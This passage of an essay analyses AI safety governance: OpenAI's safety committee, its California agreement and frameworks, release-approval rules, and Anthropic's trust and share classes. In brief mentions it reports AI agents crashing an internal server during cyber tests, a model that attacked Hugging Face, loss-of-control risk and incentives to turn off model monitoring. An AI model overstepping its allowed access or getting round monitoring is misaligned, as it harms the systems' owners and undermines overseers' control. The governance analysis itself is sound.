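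This reply works, but it concedes most of Rousseau's point. Hegel never thought a trade association could look after society on its own, so anyone who uses his argument to defend a company's safety committee has to include the supervision as well, perhaps by letting a regulator confirm the committee's members. As far as the companies have disclosed, no government or electorate chose any member of the committees described earlier.

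Another reply is that professionals can be loyal to something besides their employer. A hospital cannot simply order its doctors to harm patients, partly because a doctor who obeyed could lose the right to practise. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, look for people inside AI companies who could play a similar role, and suggest safety auditors, ethics boards and red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses. One of their examples, from Braithwaite's work on the drug industry, is a rule that the chief executive must personally sign any decision to overrule an adverse finding by quality control. The rule makes it harder for the quality manager's superiors to ignore the finding quietly.

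Professional loyalty works best when someone outside the company can enforce it. AI engineers have no licence to lose, so they depend more on their employer's good opinion than doctors do. Their loyalty can also favour the company. Cohen and Suzor note that when OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, staff threatened to resign unless he returned. Their threats helped defeat the board, which was supposed to protect the public mission, although many employees may have thought its decision was wrong.

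A profession is also a partial body. AI safety researchers have a reason to tolerate one more training run if they want to keep working on the most advanced models, and a reason to exaggerate the danger if public fear of AI brings them money and influence. So the reply shows that a committee's members need not think like the company, but not that they will think like the public.

Marx argued that the state was partial too, because the officials whom Hegel trusted to supervise the associations were an association themselves, "a particular, closed society within the state". He said that they came to treat their department's aims as the state's, pursued promotion for its own sake, and used secrecy to protect their position. He added that senior officials relied on junior ones to understand the details, while junior officials assumed that their seniors understood the general interest, so each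 group misled the other.

A safety committee could make the same mistake. Directors may trust the technical staff to have tested a model properly, while the staff trust the directors to know how much danger the public would accept. Both groups can then approve a release without anyone having examined what the public would accept.

Marx was right that a government overseer may have its own agenda. Austin quotes an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating AI companies, as saying that the United States must win the AI race "absolutely". *Marx's Democratization of Hegel's Philosophy of Right* points out that Marx never seriously questioned Hegel's assumption that civil servants would know enough to regulate in everyone's interest. For AI, whether officials know enough is at least as doubtful as their motives.

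But none of this is a reason to trust the company's committee. Even if every possible overseer is biased, letting the company supply the only one is a bad solution. It is better to have several overseers with different biases who check each other. Rousseau's preference for many equal associations supports this, as does a passage in Hegel in which associations restrain officials from below while the officials' superiors restrain them from above. Cohen and Suzor take a similar idea from Braithwaite, who wanted "many semi-autonomous powers recursively checking one another".

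Even if Marx's criticism is right, citizens can challenge a public official's decision in court, and voters can eventually remove the politicians who appointed that official. People outside a company usually have no comparable way to challenge its safety committee.

### Interests, risks and authority

So far, partiality has meant favouring the wrong people. A safety committee can also be partial in what it treats as a risk, or because nobody authorised it to choose for others. These problems have different remedies, and solving one does not necessarily solve the others.

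A committee is partial in its **interests** if it gives the company's gains more weight than strangers' losses. Shares and salaries are the obvious causes, though friendship and loyalty can have the same effect. Removing members' financial stakes helps with this problem more than with the other two.

A committee is partial in its view of **risks** if it looks for some dangers and overlooks others. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI closely tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An earlier version also tracked persuasion, which OpenAI moved to other policies. There are reasonable arguments for both lists, but the current one gives staff no reason to hold back a model because it is unusually good at changing voters' minds.

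Even a committee that makes wise decisions lacks authority if the people who would bear a risk never gave it the right to accept that risk for them.

A safety committee can miss an important danger even when its members have no financial conflict of interest. Suppose a developer appoints five unpaid professors: a virologist, a cryptographer and three computer scientists. They own no shares, have independent incomes and care about strangers as much as about themselves. The company shows them a model for lonely teenagers to talk to. They confirm that it gives no useful help with viruses or hacking, and they approve it. The most important danger may be that teenagers will become dependent on the model, but the professors never ask about this because it is outside their expertise and was not on the company's list.

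Suppose the professors add a psychologist and an economist and examine every harm they can think of. They then review a model that will save 100 million users $200 each, a total of $20 billion. Criminals will also use it to take $10,000 each from one million people, a total of $10 billion. The committee weighs everyone's money equally, finds a net gain of $10 billion and approves the release. The victims could accept these figures and still ask who gave seven strangers the right to let them lose money so that other people could save it.

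More expertise would not give a committee an answer for the people harmed by a release. The calculation behind a release decision hides this problem because it adds everyone's losses into one figure, D, regardless of who loses what. The committee would have a better answer if a law guaranteed the victims compensation, or if an elected legislature had decided that society should accept such losses.

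The risks of releasing an AI model are less reciprocal than everyday risks such as those of driving. Drivers put other people at risk without asking their permission, but the law limits how they drive, and most of those at risk also benefit from driving or being driven. When an AI model is released, a few companies impose the risk, and many of the people who bear it have no say and may never use the product.

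A legal duty to the public does not give a company's own body the authority to act for society as a whole. The arrangements at OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust can make directors and trustees consider other people's interests. They resemble a guardian's duty to a child, but a court can appoint and supervise a guardian, and children need guardians because they cannot yet choose for themselves. Most of the people an AI model might harm are adults who could choose if asked.

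The objection is much stronger against a committee that approves risks than against one that refuses them. A company needs no public mandate to keep its own product off the market. Refusal can still harm people, for example if patients wait longer for a medicine or a more reckless rival takes the lead. But they usually had no right to the product, while people do have a claim not to have serious dangers imposed on them. A committee that can only refuse therefore needs less authority than one whose approval is supposed to settle the matter for everyone.

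### Altman's "some bad things"

A dispute in October 2026 concerned the same problem. Sunil (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things'* that Altman told Politico the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. He would not give up those benefits for a guarantee against hacks, scams and other misuse, because he expected people to do far more good than harm. But he did not accept "the really catastrophic risks", such as a serious loss of control to AI.

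*Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman rejected the idea that one laboratory should keep dangerous AI to itself and share out the gains. He was explaining how his views differed from those of Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Anthropic replied that the rules it proposed applied only to the most advanced models.

Altman's critics attacked his right to decide and his motives. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected to "a handful of tech oligarchs" making the decision for everyone else. Austin wrote, "Nobody elected Altman to make that choice." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused Altman of asking people to put up with harm so that he and others could become rich and powerful.

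Marcus may be right about the motive, but that would not make the argument wrong. Every society accepts some harm from useful things such as cars and electricity, and a rule against all misuse would have prevented email. The claim that people should accept some bad outcomes is almost certainly true, but it leaves open the hard questions of how much harm to accept, who suffers it and who decides.

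Altman's exception for catastrophes requires someone to judge which dangers are catastrophic and how likely they are. According to Sunil, Altman told Fortune that he would not accept a one-in-ten chance of AI killing people before 2030, and insisted that OpenAI had not taken such a risk. Yet Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's safety committee, put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. These figures describe different events, and Christiano's is not an estimate of the risk that OpenAI alone would add. But two people who both want to rule out catastrophe could still disagree about whether to release a particular model.

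Austin cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In another poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. The results suggest that most Americans want more caution than Altman does. They are weaker evidence about any particular release, because the respondents had not seen test results or weighed a specific benefit against a specific harm. The polls also leave out everyone outside the United States.

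The complaint that nobody elected Altman addresses only part of Austin's standard, which is that governance must be representative, transparent and accountable. If winning an election were enough, President Trump's preference for speed would override a safety committee's caution. Austin reports that Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development down, and argues that these threats involved no legislation, open process or public vote.

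No one elected Amodei to delay Anthropic's next model either. His decision is easier to defend because it held back his own company and did not expose other people to a new danger.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could improve Altman's decision without giving him the authority his critics say he lacks. If it examined the likely scams and hacks and agreed that the benefits outweighed them, the public would have better reason to think the calculation was correct. But nobody elected Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, either. If the committee blocked a model's release until OpenAI reduced the danger, it could protect people without claiming to speak for them.

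### Asking the public

One possible remedy is to ask the people a committee is supposed to protect. In public deliberation, a group of citizens, ideally a cross-section of the population, hears evidence, discusses a question and makes recommendations. This is more informative than a poll because participants can learn about the drawbacks of each choice and change their minds.

Cohen and Suzor describe several attempts by AI companies to involve the public: citizens' assemblies at Meta, an OpenAI programme to fund research on democratic methods, and a 2023 exercise in which Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models. The resulting rules overlapped by only about half with those Anthropic's staff had written. This is some evidence that even well-meaning employees of a company do not automatically share the public's priorities.

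The exercise also let the public influence only part of the training process, and participants had to accept the rest of the model's development as it was, according to *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*. They could say how a chatbot should behave, but not whether Anthropic should build a more powerful one. Cohen and Suzor warn that companies may leave out the topics most likely to interfere with their business. Participants may also not represent everyone a general-purpose model affects, and the company usually decides whether to follow their advice.

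Because of these problems, some critics distrust the whole approach. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* calls ethics boards and public forums "window dressing" when a company keeps full control of the outcome. The criticism is fair for a company that advertises a consultation and then ignores it. But even a weak consultation can uncover a danger that a committee of experts missed, so it can help a company choose which risks to consider, though it adds nothing to the company's authority.

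Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* draws a more hopeful comparison with early democratic constitutions. Men wrote most of them without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of throwing the constitutions away. An imperfect public process for AI might improve in the same way. But the comparison has a weakness, because a company can decide not to hold another consultation, whereas people left out of those constitutions could campaign for changes that then bound the government.

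For this reason, Cohen and Suzor care less about reaching a consensus than about letting people challenge decisions. They think outsiders need ways to organise, independent sources of information and a division of power so that no single group controls everything. A rough example of such a challenge comes from Florida, which, according to Sunil, asked a judge around the time of Altman's interview to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. Whatever the merits of that case, OpenAI would have to answer the state's argument before a judge the company did not appoint.

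Others want governments to make public deliberation a regular part of policy. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* argues that voluntary experiments are not enough. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* proposes a permanent channel between local communities and international negotiations, partly because decisions made without the public would lack legitimacy and could cause a backlash. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* lists existing examples outside the companies, such as a civic assembly in Snohomish and a series of panels in Utah.

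A citizens' assembly could set the standard for new models in advance, but it could not review each one. Developers release models often, some test results are too dangerous to publish, and citizens would need weeks to understand each case. The assembly might require developers to test whether teenagers become dependent on a model as well as whether it helps people make viruses, set the largest added chance of disaster it would accept, and require compensation for victims of foreseeable scams. A legislature could then give the standard legal force, which would supply the public approval that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted and that most companies' own rules lack. The safety committee would only have to judge whether a particular model met the standard, which its members' expertise qualifies them to do.

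## What must a committee be able to decide?

A committee can correctly judge that a model falls short of a standard and still change nothing if management is free to release the model anyway. How much the committee can change depends on its mandate, the written statement of its purpose, its scope and the decisions it may make.

Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier describe several possible roles for an ethics board in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023). It could advise the directors, oversee model releases, support risk assessments, review the company's risk management or act as a contact for whistleblowers. Whether its decisions bind the company is a separate choice, so a long list of duties doesn't guarantee a committee any power, and one with a single narrow duty can still have a veto.

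Suppose a developer's new model might help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and its safety committee wants an extra month for safeguards. A badly drafted mandate could prevent that delay in several ways. If the committee's aim is to protect the company's reputation, it has little reason to worry about an attack that nobody could trace to the model. If its remit covers only releases to customers, management can use the model inside the company without asking. If only new models trigger a review, management can call this one an update. If the committee can only advise, management can ignore its advice. And if a release goes ahead unless the committee objects, management can send the test results the night before launch, leaving the committee little time to review them.

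Power also comes in degrees, from requiring a particular safeguard to delaying or halting a release. A committee that can only advise or halt a release may let moderate problems pass because a halt seems excessive.

### What the California agreement gives OpenAI's committee

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) covers most of these points for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

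On safety and security issues, Clause 8 requires the directors of OpenAI's commercial company to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who balance profit against other interests. In the earlier release calculation, a director would have to ignore the company's gain and count the damage to everyone, including damage the company would never have to pay for.

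Clause 8 is weak because it restricts directors' reasons, which nobody else can observe. The mission is also broad enough that a director who believes humanity is safer with OpenAI in the lead could still consider some commercial reasons.

Under clause 9, the committee keeps the authority that the nonprofit's board granted it in a written consent of September 15, 2024, including oversight of safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". The nonprofit and the commercial company must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area.

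An approval right normally means that an action cannot proceed without approval. But clause 9 requires the right to be consistent with practice before the restructuring. OpenAI had described that practice as briefings before major releases and a power, shared with the full board, to delay them. The contract might therefore require the committee to approve every release, or it might let each release proceed unless the committee objects. OpenAI has to give the California Attorney General a copy of the contract, but as of September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, it had published neither the contract nor the 2024 consent, so outsiders could not tell which reading was right.

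Clause 11 lets the committee require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Management therefore cannot defeat an objection just by showing that the model passed the company's tests. The nonprofit must notify California before making any material change to the committee's authority. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same halting power and the same mission-only rule among Delaware's conditions. Delaware also requires advance notice of significant governance changes, so OpenAI would have to notify both states before significantly weakening the committee.

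Clause 11 mentions halting a release but not halting a training run or a test. The committee might still be able to stop one, because clause 9 covers development and a pause could count as a safeguard. But a company lawyer could argue that halting a release is the most the committee can do. This matters because the model that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. Not For Private Gain reports that after AI agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. A committee that reviews only releases would not have reviewed that decision.

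### One release, from test to launch

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, and plans to launch it on a Thursday.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release. It also applies to AI agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff will use them, and to major changes in how customers can use an existing model, such as letting them retrain it. The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases. This case is clear, so the staff run their automated tests and send the group a report.

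The scores pass the warning level that OpenAI had set in advance. The group could ask for a "deep dive", which might include attacks by human experts or a study by an outside laboratory. Instead it concludes that the model has reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, because the model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must now have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model.

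The staff propose training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how customers use it. The group finds that the monitoring misses too many attacks. It recommends giving the model only to vetted security firms for the first six weeks. This restriction is fairly mild because the framework tells the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

The chief executive disagrees. He accepts the remaining risk and keeps the Thursday launch for everyone. The group cannot stop him. It also cannot delay the launch by leaving its review unfinished, because the framework explicitly denies it the ability to "filibuster".

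Only the Safety and Security Committee can now intervene. Under the framework, it can review management's decisions and demand reports, while the board can reverse a decision. Under the California agreement, the committee can itself impose the six-week restriction or halt the release. The framework does not explicitly require the chief executive to tell the committee that he has overruled the advisory group, although OpenAI said in 2024 that management would brief the committee before major releases. If the committee learns of the decision on Wednesday because a member asks, the restriction takes effect in time, but if it finds out on Friday, criminals may already be using the model. OpenAI could still withdraw the model from its own servers, but if it had published the weights, the numbers that make the model work, it could not recall them.

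### What happens if the committee says nothing?

Now suppose that OpenAI could release nothing without the committee's approval. If the committee had not voted by Thursday, the model would not be released. Even with the same members and expertise, the committee would block the release by not voting, instead of allowing it.

A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a committee reviews half of all proposed releases in time, recognises the danger in 80% of the dangerous models it reviews, and wrongly objects to 10% of the safe ones.

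| Rule | Dangerous releases stopped | Safe releases held up |
|---|---|---|
| The release proceeds unless the committee objects | 40% | 5% |
| The release waits until the committee approves | 90% | 55% |

If the committee reviewed every release in time, both rules would stop 80% of the dangerous models and hold up 10% of the safe ones. The choice of rule matters only when the committee fails to act, which may happen often at OpenAI. Its committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the commercial company.

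The rule also affects how managers behave before the committee meets. If a release goes ahead unless the committee objects, a manager who expects an objection has a reason to send a long report late. If the release needs the committee's approval, the same manager wants the committee to understand the report quickly, and has a reason to pay for staff who can help.

An AI developer could let small updates proceed after a short wait unless the committee objects, and require the committee's approval for any model that reaches a danger threshold. American drug regulation combines the same two rules. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it.

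OpenAI already expects staff to pause a single test over an unresolved alarm, even though an unresolved objection from its Safety Advisory Group does not stop a launch. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have broken through a critical security boundary. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

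### When management writes the thresholds

If a committee reviews only models above a threshold, which models it reviews depends on whoever sets that threshold. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate decides, as with releases.

It makes sense for managers and their staff to draft the thresholds, because they know what the tests can measure and thresholds go out of date quickly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, found that the policies of all 12 developers it covered include a procedure for updates. But the thresholds' definitions also determine which dangers anyone looks for.

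Under the Preparedness Framework, harm is severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says its other safety work covers smaller harms. Still, a model that could help someone kill 300 people would not meet this threshold on that ground alone. To qualify for close tracking, a danger must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Emotional dependence on chatbots would probably fail the last test even if it affected millions, because it develops slowly and people might recover from it.

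The framework also lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

These conditions are better than general permission to follow competitors, but a company can be more protective than a reckless rival and still be unsafe. Management would also be judging its own competitor. Anthropic's policy requires its board and its trust to approve a risk report that relies heavily on rivals' behaviour, while OpenAI's framework does not assign this judgment to anyone outside the ordinary decision-making chain.

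Clause 11 partly solves the problem, because OpenAI's committee can halt a release that meets every threshold. But the committee would first have to know about the danger, and the staff design their tests around the thresholds. A committee would be stronger if changes to the thresholds needed its approval. The company could also apply any looser threshold only to models whose training had not yet begun, so that nobody could loosen a threshold to release a model that would otherwise fail it.

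### Two frameworks and an unfinished revision

OpenAI's second rulebook, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, exists mainly to satisfy the law. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down" version of the Preparedness Framework, but it is weaker in some respects and stronger in others.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from one incident |
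| Main risks | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Use inside OpenAI | Covers significant new agents | Covers some cases, mainly where a model might escape oversight |
| Most dangerous capabilities | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Describes the capabilities but requires no halt to development |
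| Outside testers | OpenAI will use them if it thinks a release warrants it and they are available | OpenAI "may" use them |

The newer document covers smaller disasters and more kinds of danger, including manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework. Its requirements for OpenAI are weaker, though. OpenAI must not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, but the company decides what is acceptable. It also admits that its approach to manipulation is still exploratory.

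The critics' strongest point is that California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, but the promise to halt development is in the Preparedness Framework, which the company can more easily change or ignore. Yet when it published the newer Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

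The promise to halt was soon tested. The Preparedness Framework has two main danger levels, High and Critical. High means a significant increase in an existing risk, while Critical means a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, such as a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

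On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in a model called Astra. On August 18, it said it would revise the framework, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios. By then OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The announcement did not mention the Safety and Security Committee, so management may have made these decisions alone.

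Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model. The framework still contained no safeguards for that level. Not For Private Gain accuses OpenAI of improvising them "at the moment of need".

OpenAI has a partial defence. It paused work at considerable cost, it described new protections in public, and the framework does not require it to specify Critical safeguards in the framework itself. The protections may have been good. But management decided what counted as adequate when it already had a dangerous model it wanted to keep developing. If the committee had approved a standard a year earlier, it could have compared OpenAI's measures with that standard instead of with OpenAI's current opinion.

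OpenAI had not finished revising its Preparedness Framework by September 28, when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes protections during research, internal use and public release. No new version of the Preparedness Framework appears to have followed by early December.

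If OpenAI's September proposal became a binding rule, it would help a safety committee because reviews would usually start earlier, before the company had spent most of the money and set a launch date. But the California agreement is least clear about this stage, so OpenAI would also need to say whether the committee could halt a training run.

### Pay, budgets and computing power

A committee with power over money could influence managers before any particular release was at stake. Suppose an executive will earn a $5 million bonus for launching a model this quarter, but would lose $8 million if caught skipping a required safety test. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the expected penalty is $4 million, which is less than the bonus. The expected penalty exceeds the bonus only when the chance of discovery is above 62.5%. A contractual penalty therefore helps only if someone is likely to find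 out that the test was skipped.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has no published authority over pay. The California agreement gives the commercial company a separate compensation committee, and neither of OpenAI's frameworks links pay to safety. No leading developer appears to have published a rule that ties its executives' pay to the safety of its AI models.

Microsoft has done something similar for cybersecurity. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that one third of the individual performance part of senior executives' bonuses would depend on their cybersecurity work. The change followed a breach in which Chinese hackers read American officials' email. The rule covers the security of Microsoft's products and systems, not the dangers of its AI, but it shows that a large technology company can include such a term in its executives' pay.

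A crude target could make things worse. If executives lose money for each reported incident, they have a reason to discourage reports. A safety committee could instead advise the board on whether managers ran the required tests, disclosed problems promptly and fixed them on time.

Budgets matter because a committee cannot object to a danger that nobody had time to find. The Preparedness Framework makes OpenAI's leadership responsible for providing the resources to carry it out. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Even if OpenAI is right, a veto over releases would not stop management from reorganising the people whose findings a safety committee depends on.

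Clause 13 of the California agreement gives the nonprofit an unusually strong remedy. The commercial company must provide, free of charge, the staff, technology and other support that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If they cannot agree on what is reasonable, the nonprofit board's view prevails. The nonprofit could use this power to obtain a team of researchers for the Safety and Security Committee and access to unreleased models. But the nonprofit's full board, not the committee, has the final say, and most of that board's members also sit on the board of the commercial company, which would bear the cost.

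Computing power is a budget too, and often a scarcer one. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, though the figure varies widely between tasks. Suppose a research team has 120 units of computing power, and full monitoring uses 20 of them, leaving 100 for experiments. If the team can turn monitoring off and use all 120 units for experiments, it has an incentive to do so. A committee that can reserve the 20 units for monitoring in advance removes that incentive without blocking anything, because turning monitoring off would no longer give the team more computing power for experiments.

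### The case against a strong veto

The strongest practical objection to requiring the committee's approval is delay. OpenAI releases models often, and part-time directors may need weeks to understand one. Patients, businesses and security teams might have to wait for useful tools in the meantime. A rule that covered every change could also delay a better safeguard or a fix for a security flaw. A sensible mandate would exempt changes that only add protection, give the committee a deadline for ordinary reviews and let it extend the deadline when it can name the evidence it lacks.

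Committees also make mistakes, and their members' own incentives may push them towards refusal. They would be blamed for approving a model that caused a disaster, but nobody may ever find out that a model they blocked would have helped a researcher find a cure sooner. Clause 8 does not justify such caution, since the mission is to benefit humanity and not just to avoid harming it, but fear of blame may influence members more than the mission does. Asking the committee to record the benefits a delay would be expected to hold back, as well as the danger it would prevent, could help a little.

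A veto over public releases alone can also shift risk to internal use. If management needs permission to sell a model but not to use it internally, it can withhold the model from the public and use it to develop the next one. Outsiders would then know less about the danger, and the company might develop models even faster. Extending the veto to internal use would close this gap, but the committee would have many more decisions to make.

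A committee may also make managers feel less responsible for safety. Suppose managers working alone would catch 80% of dangerous releases. If a committee catches half of whatever they miss, the total should rise to 90%. But managers who know that someone else will check their work may become less careful. If they now catch only 60%, the committee catches half of the remaining 40%, and the total is 80%, the same as without a committee. After an accident, managers could point to the committee's approval, while the committee could blame the managers' tests.

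One remedy is to make the chief executive state in writing, before the committee votes, that the model is safe enough to release and why. The release would still need the committee's approval, but that approval would not replace his judgment. He would remain answerable for a release the committee had approved, and he would have to take a position before knowing whether the committee would catch a mistake.

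These objections are much stronger against a veto over every update than against one limited to models at the High or Critical level. There are fewer such models to review, and they could do enormous damage. Wrongly releasing one is also harder to correct than wrongly holding it back, because the committee can lift a hold the following month but cannot undo an attack that the model has already helped someone carry out.

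## Who should sit on a committee, and who can remove them?

A committee with a strong veto may never use it if its members think like management or expect to be removed for doing so. Companies usually call these members independent, but a person can be independent of one group and still rely heavily on another. At an AI developer, a member could be too close to the managers, investors, commercial partners or founders.

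### Four kinds of independence

A committee member's independence from management depends mostly on who can remove them. Members are free to make decisions the chief executive dislikes only if the chief executive cannot dismiss them, no matter who chose them. A long, fixed term protects a member better than a short, renewable one.

The prospect of a job at the company can also tempt committee members to go easy on it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026. He left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, Kahn reports. There is no sign that Cuéllar favored Anthropic as a trustee, but his successors now know that a trustee can become an executive. A two-year ban on working for the company after leaving the trust would remove that temptation, though it might put off some good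 candidates.

A member's independence from investors depends mainly on equity and pay. If a member owns $5 million of shares and expects a delay to cut the price by 4%, voting for the delay would cost them $200,000. A fixed fee avoids this problem, provided the member has enough other income to resign without hardship. Anthropic's trustees hold no shares, and most have prominent jobs elsewhere, so they can afford to resign, but those jobs also limit the time they have for the trust.

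Overseers who can ignore investors may also damage the company. Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate, on the only three for-profit companies that had ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. One failed badly, OpenAI had already had one crisis, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Three cases are too few to show that the design is at fault, but they suggest it is hard to get right.

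Commercial partners include the cloud companies that supply a developer's computing power and the large customers that buy its models. A partner may want a model released on time even if it owns no shares. Anthropic gives partners such as Amazon and Google mostly non-voting stock, which limits their influence as shareholders. They could still have influence through their contracts, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A committee can at least require members to disclose ties to partners and stay out of decisions that affect those partners.

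Independence from the founders' outlook is the hardest kind to secure, because a member may share the founders' beliefs without owing them anything, and no rule on pay or shareholding would change that. Several early trustees came from charities in or close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. Zachary Robinson, for example, ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. More recent trustees have come from a wider range of fields. The most direct remedy would be to let different outside bodies each choose a member, but neither company does this.

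### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic set out five classes of common stock in its October 2026 prospectus, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how they divide power.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
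| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The trust elects four of the board's seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote that the founders control. If most of the founders cannot agree, their special share is voted the same way as the public's shares. The special share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then split into three groups with three-year terms, which would slow a takeover.

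The founders' votes far exceed their ownership. Each holds about 240 million Class A shares, or about 1.4% of the company, based on Lichtenberg's report that 846.8 million shares make up about 5%. Together, the seven own about 10%. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the sale, each founder's shares would be worth about $21 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but each would still have shares worth about $4 billion.

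The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors in consultation with Anthropic. In late October, four of the trust's five seats were filled: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. When Bernanke joined in July, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of both management and investors. Their shareholdings fit that description, but the company is still consulted on who joins them.

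The trust's majority on the board was brief. In April 2026 the trust appointed its fourth director, Vas Narasimhan. Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May and had not been replaced by late October, which left the trust's directors with three of the six occupied seats. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, the chief executive could break a tied board vote before the share sale unless he had a conflict of interest. If that rule survived the sale, the vacancy meant that Dario Amodei could win a vote even if all three of the trust's directors opposed him. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" to his own question about whether the trust really elects a majority of the board.

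Even with every seat filled, the trust cannot freely choose all four directors. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, reports that one of the four is a "designated" director. If the trust appoints that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such committees, but KSL reports that Anthropic used an exemption available because the trust controls its board.

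The trust can therefore choose three directors freely, and the founders can choose three. In a serious dispute between them, the seventh director, whom the employees might choose, would have the deciding vote.

### Replacing the chief executive

On a full board, the trust's four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei even if the other three objected. With one of the trust's four seats empty, the vote might tie at three to three. The result could then depend on whether the conflict-of-interest rules barred Amodei from voting on his own job.

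Suppose the trustees want to remove him, but their own directors disagree. The trustees can replace three of those directors, but they need a fourth vote. Unless the designated director agrees with them, they have to persuade either the nominating committee or Anthropic's employees.

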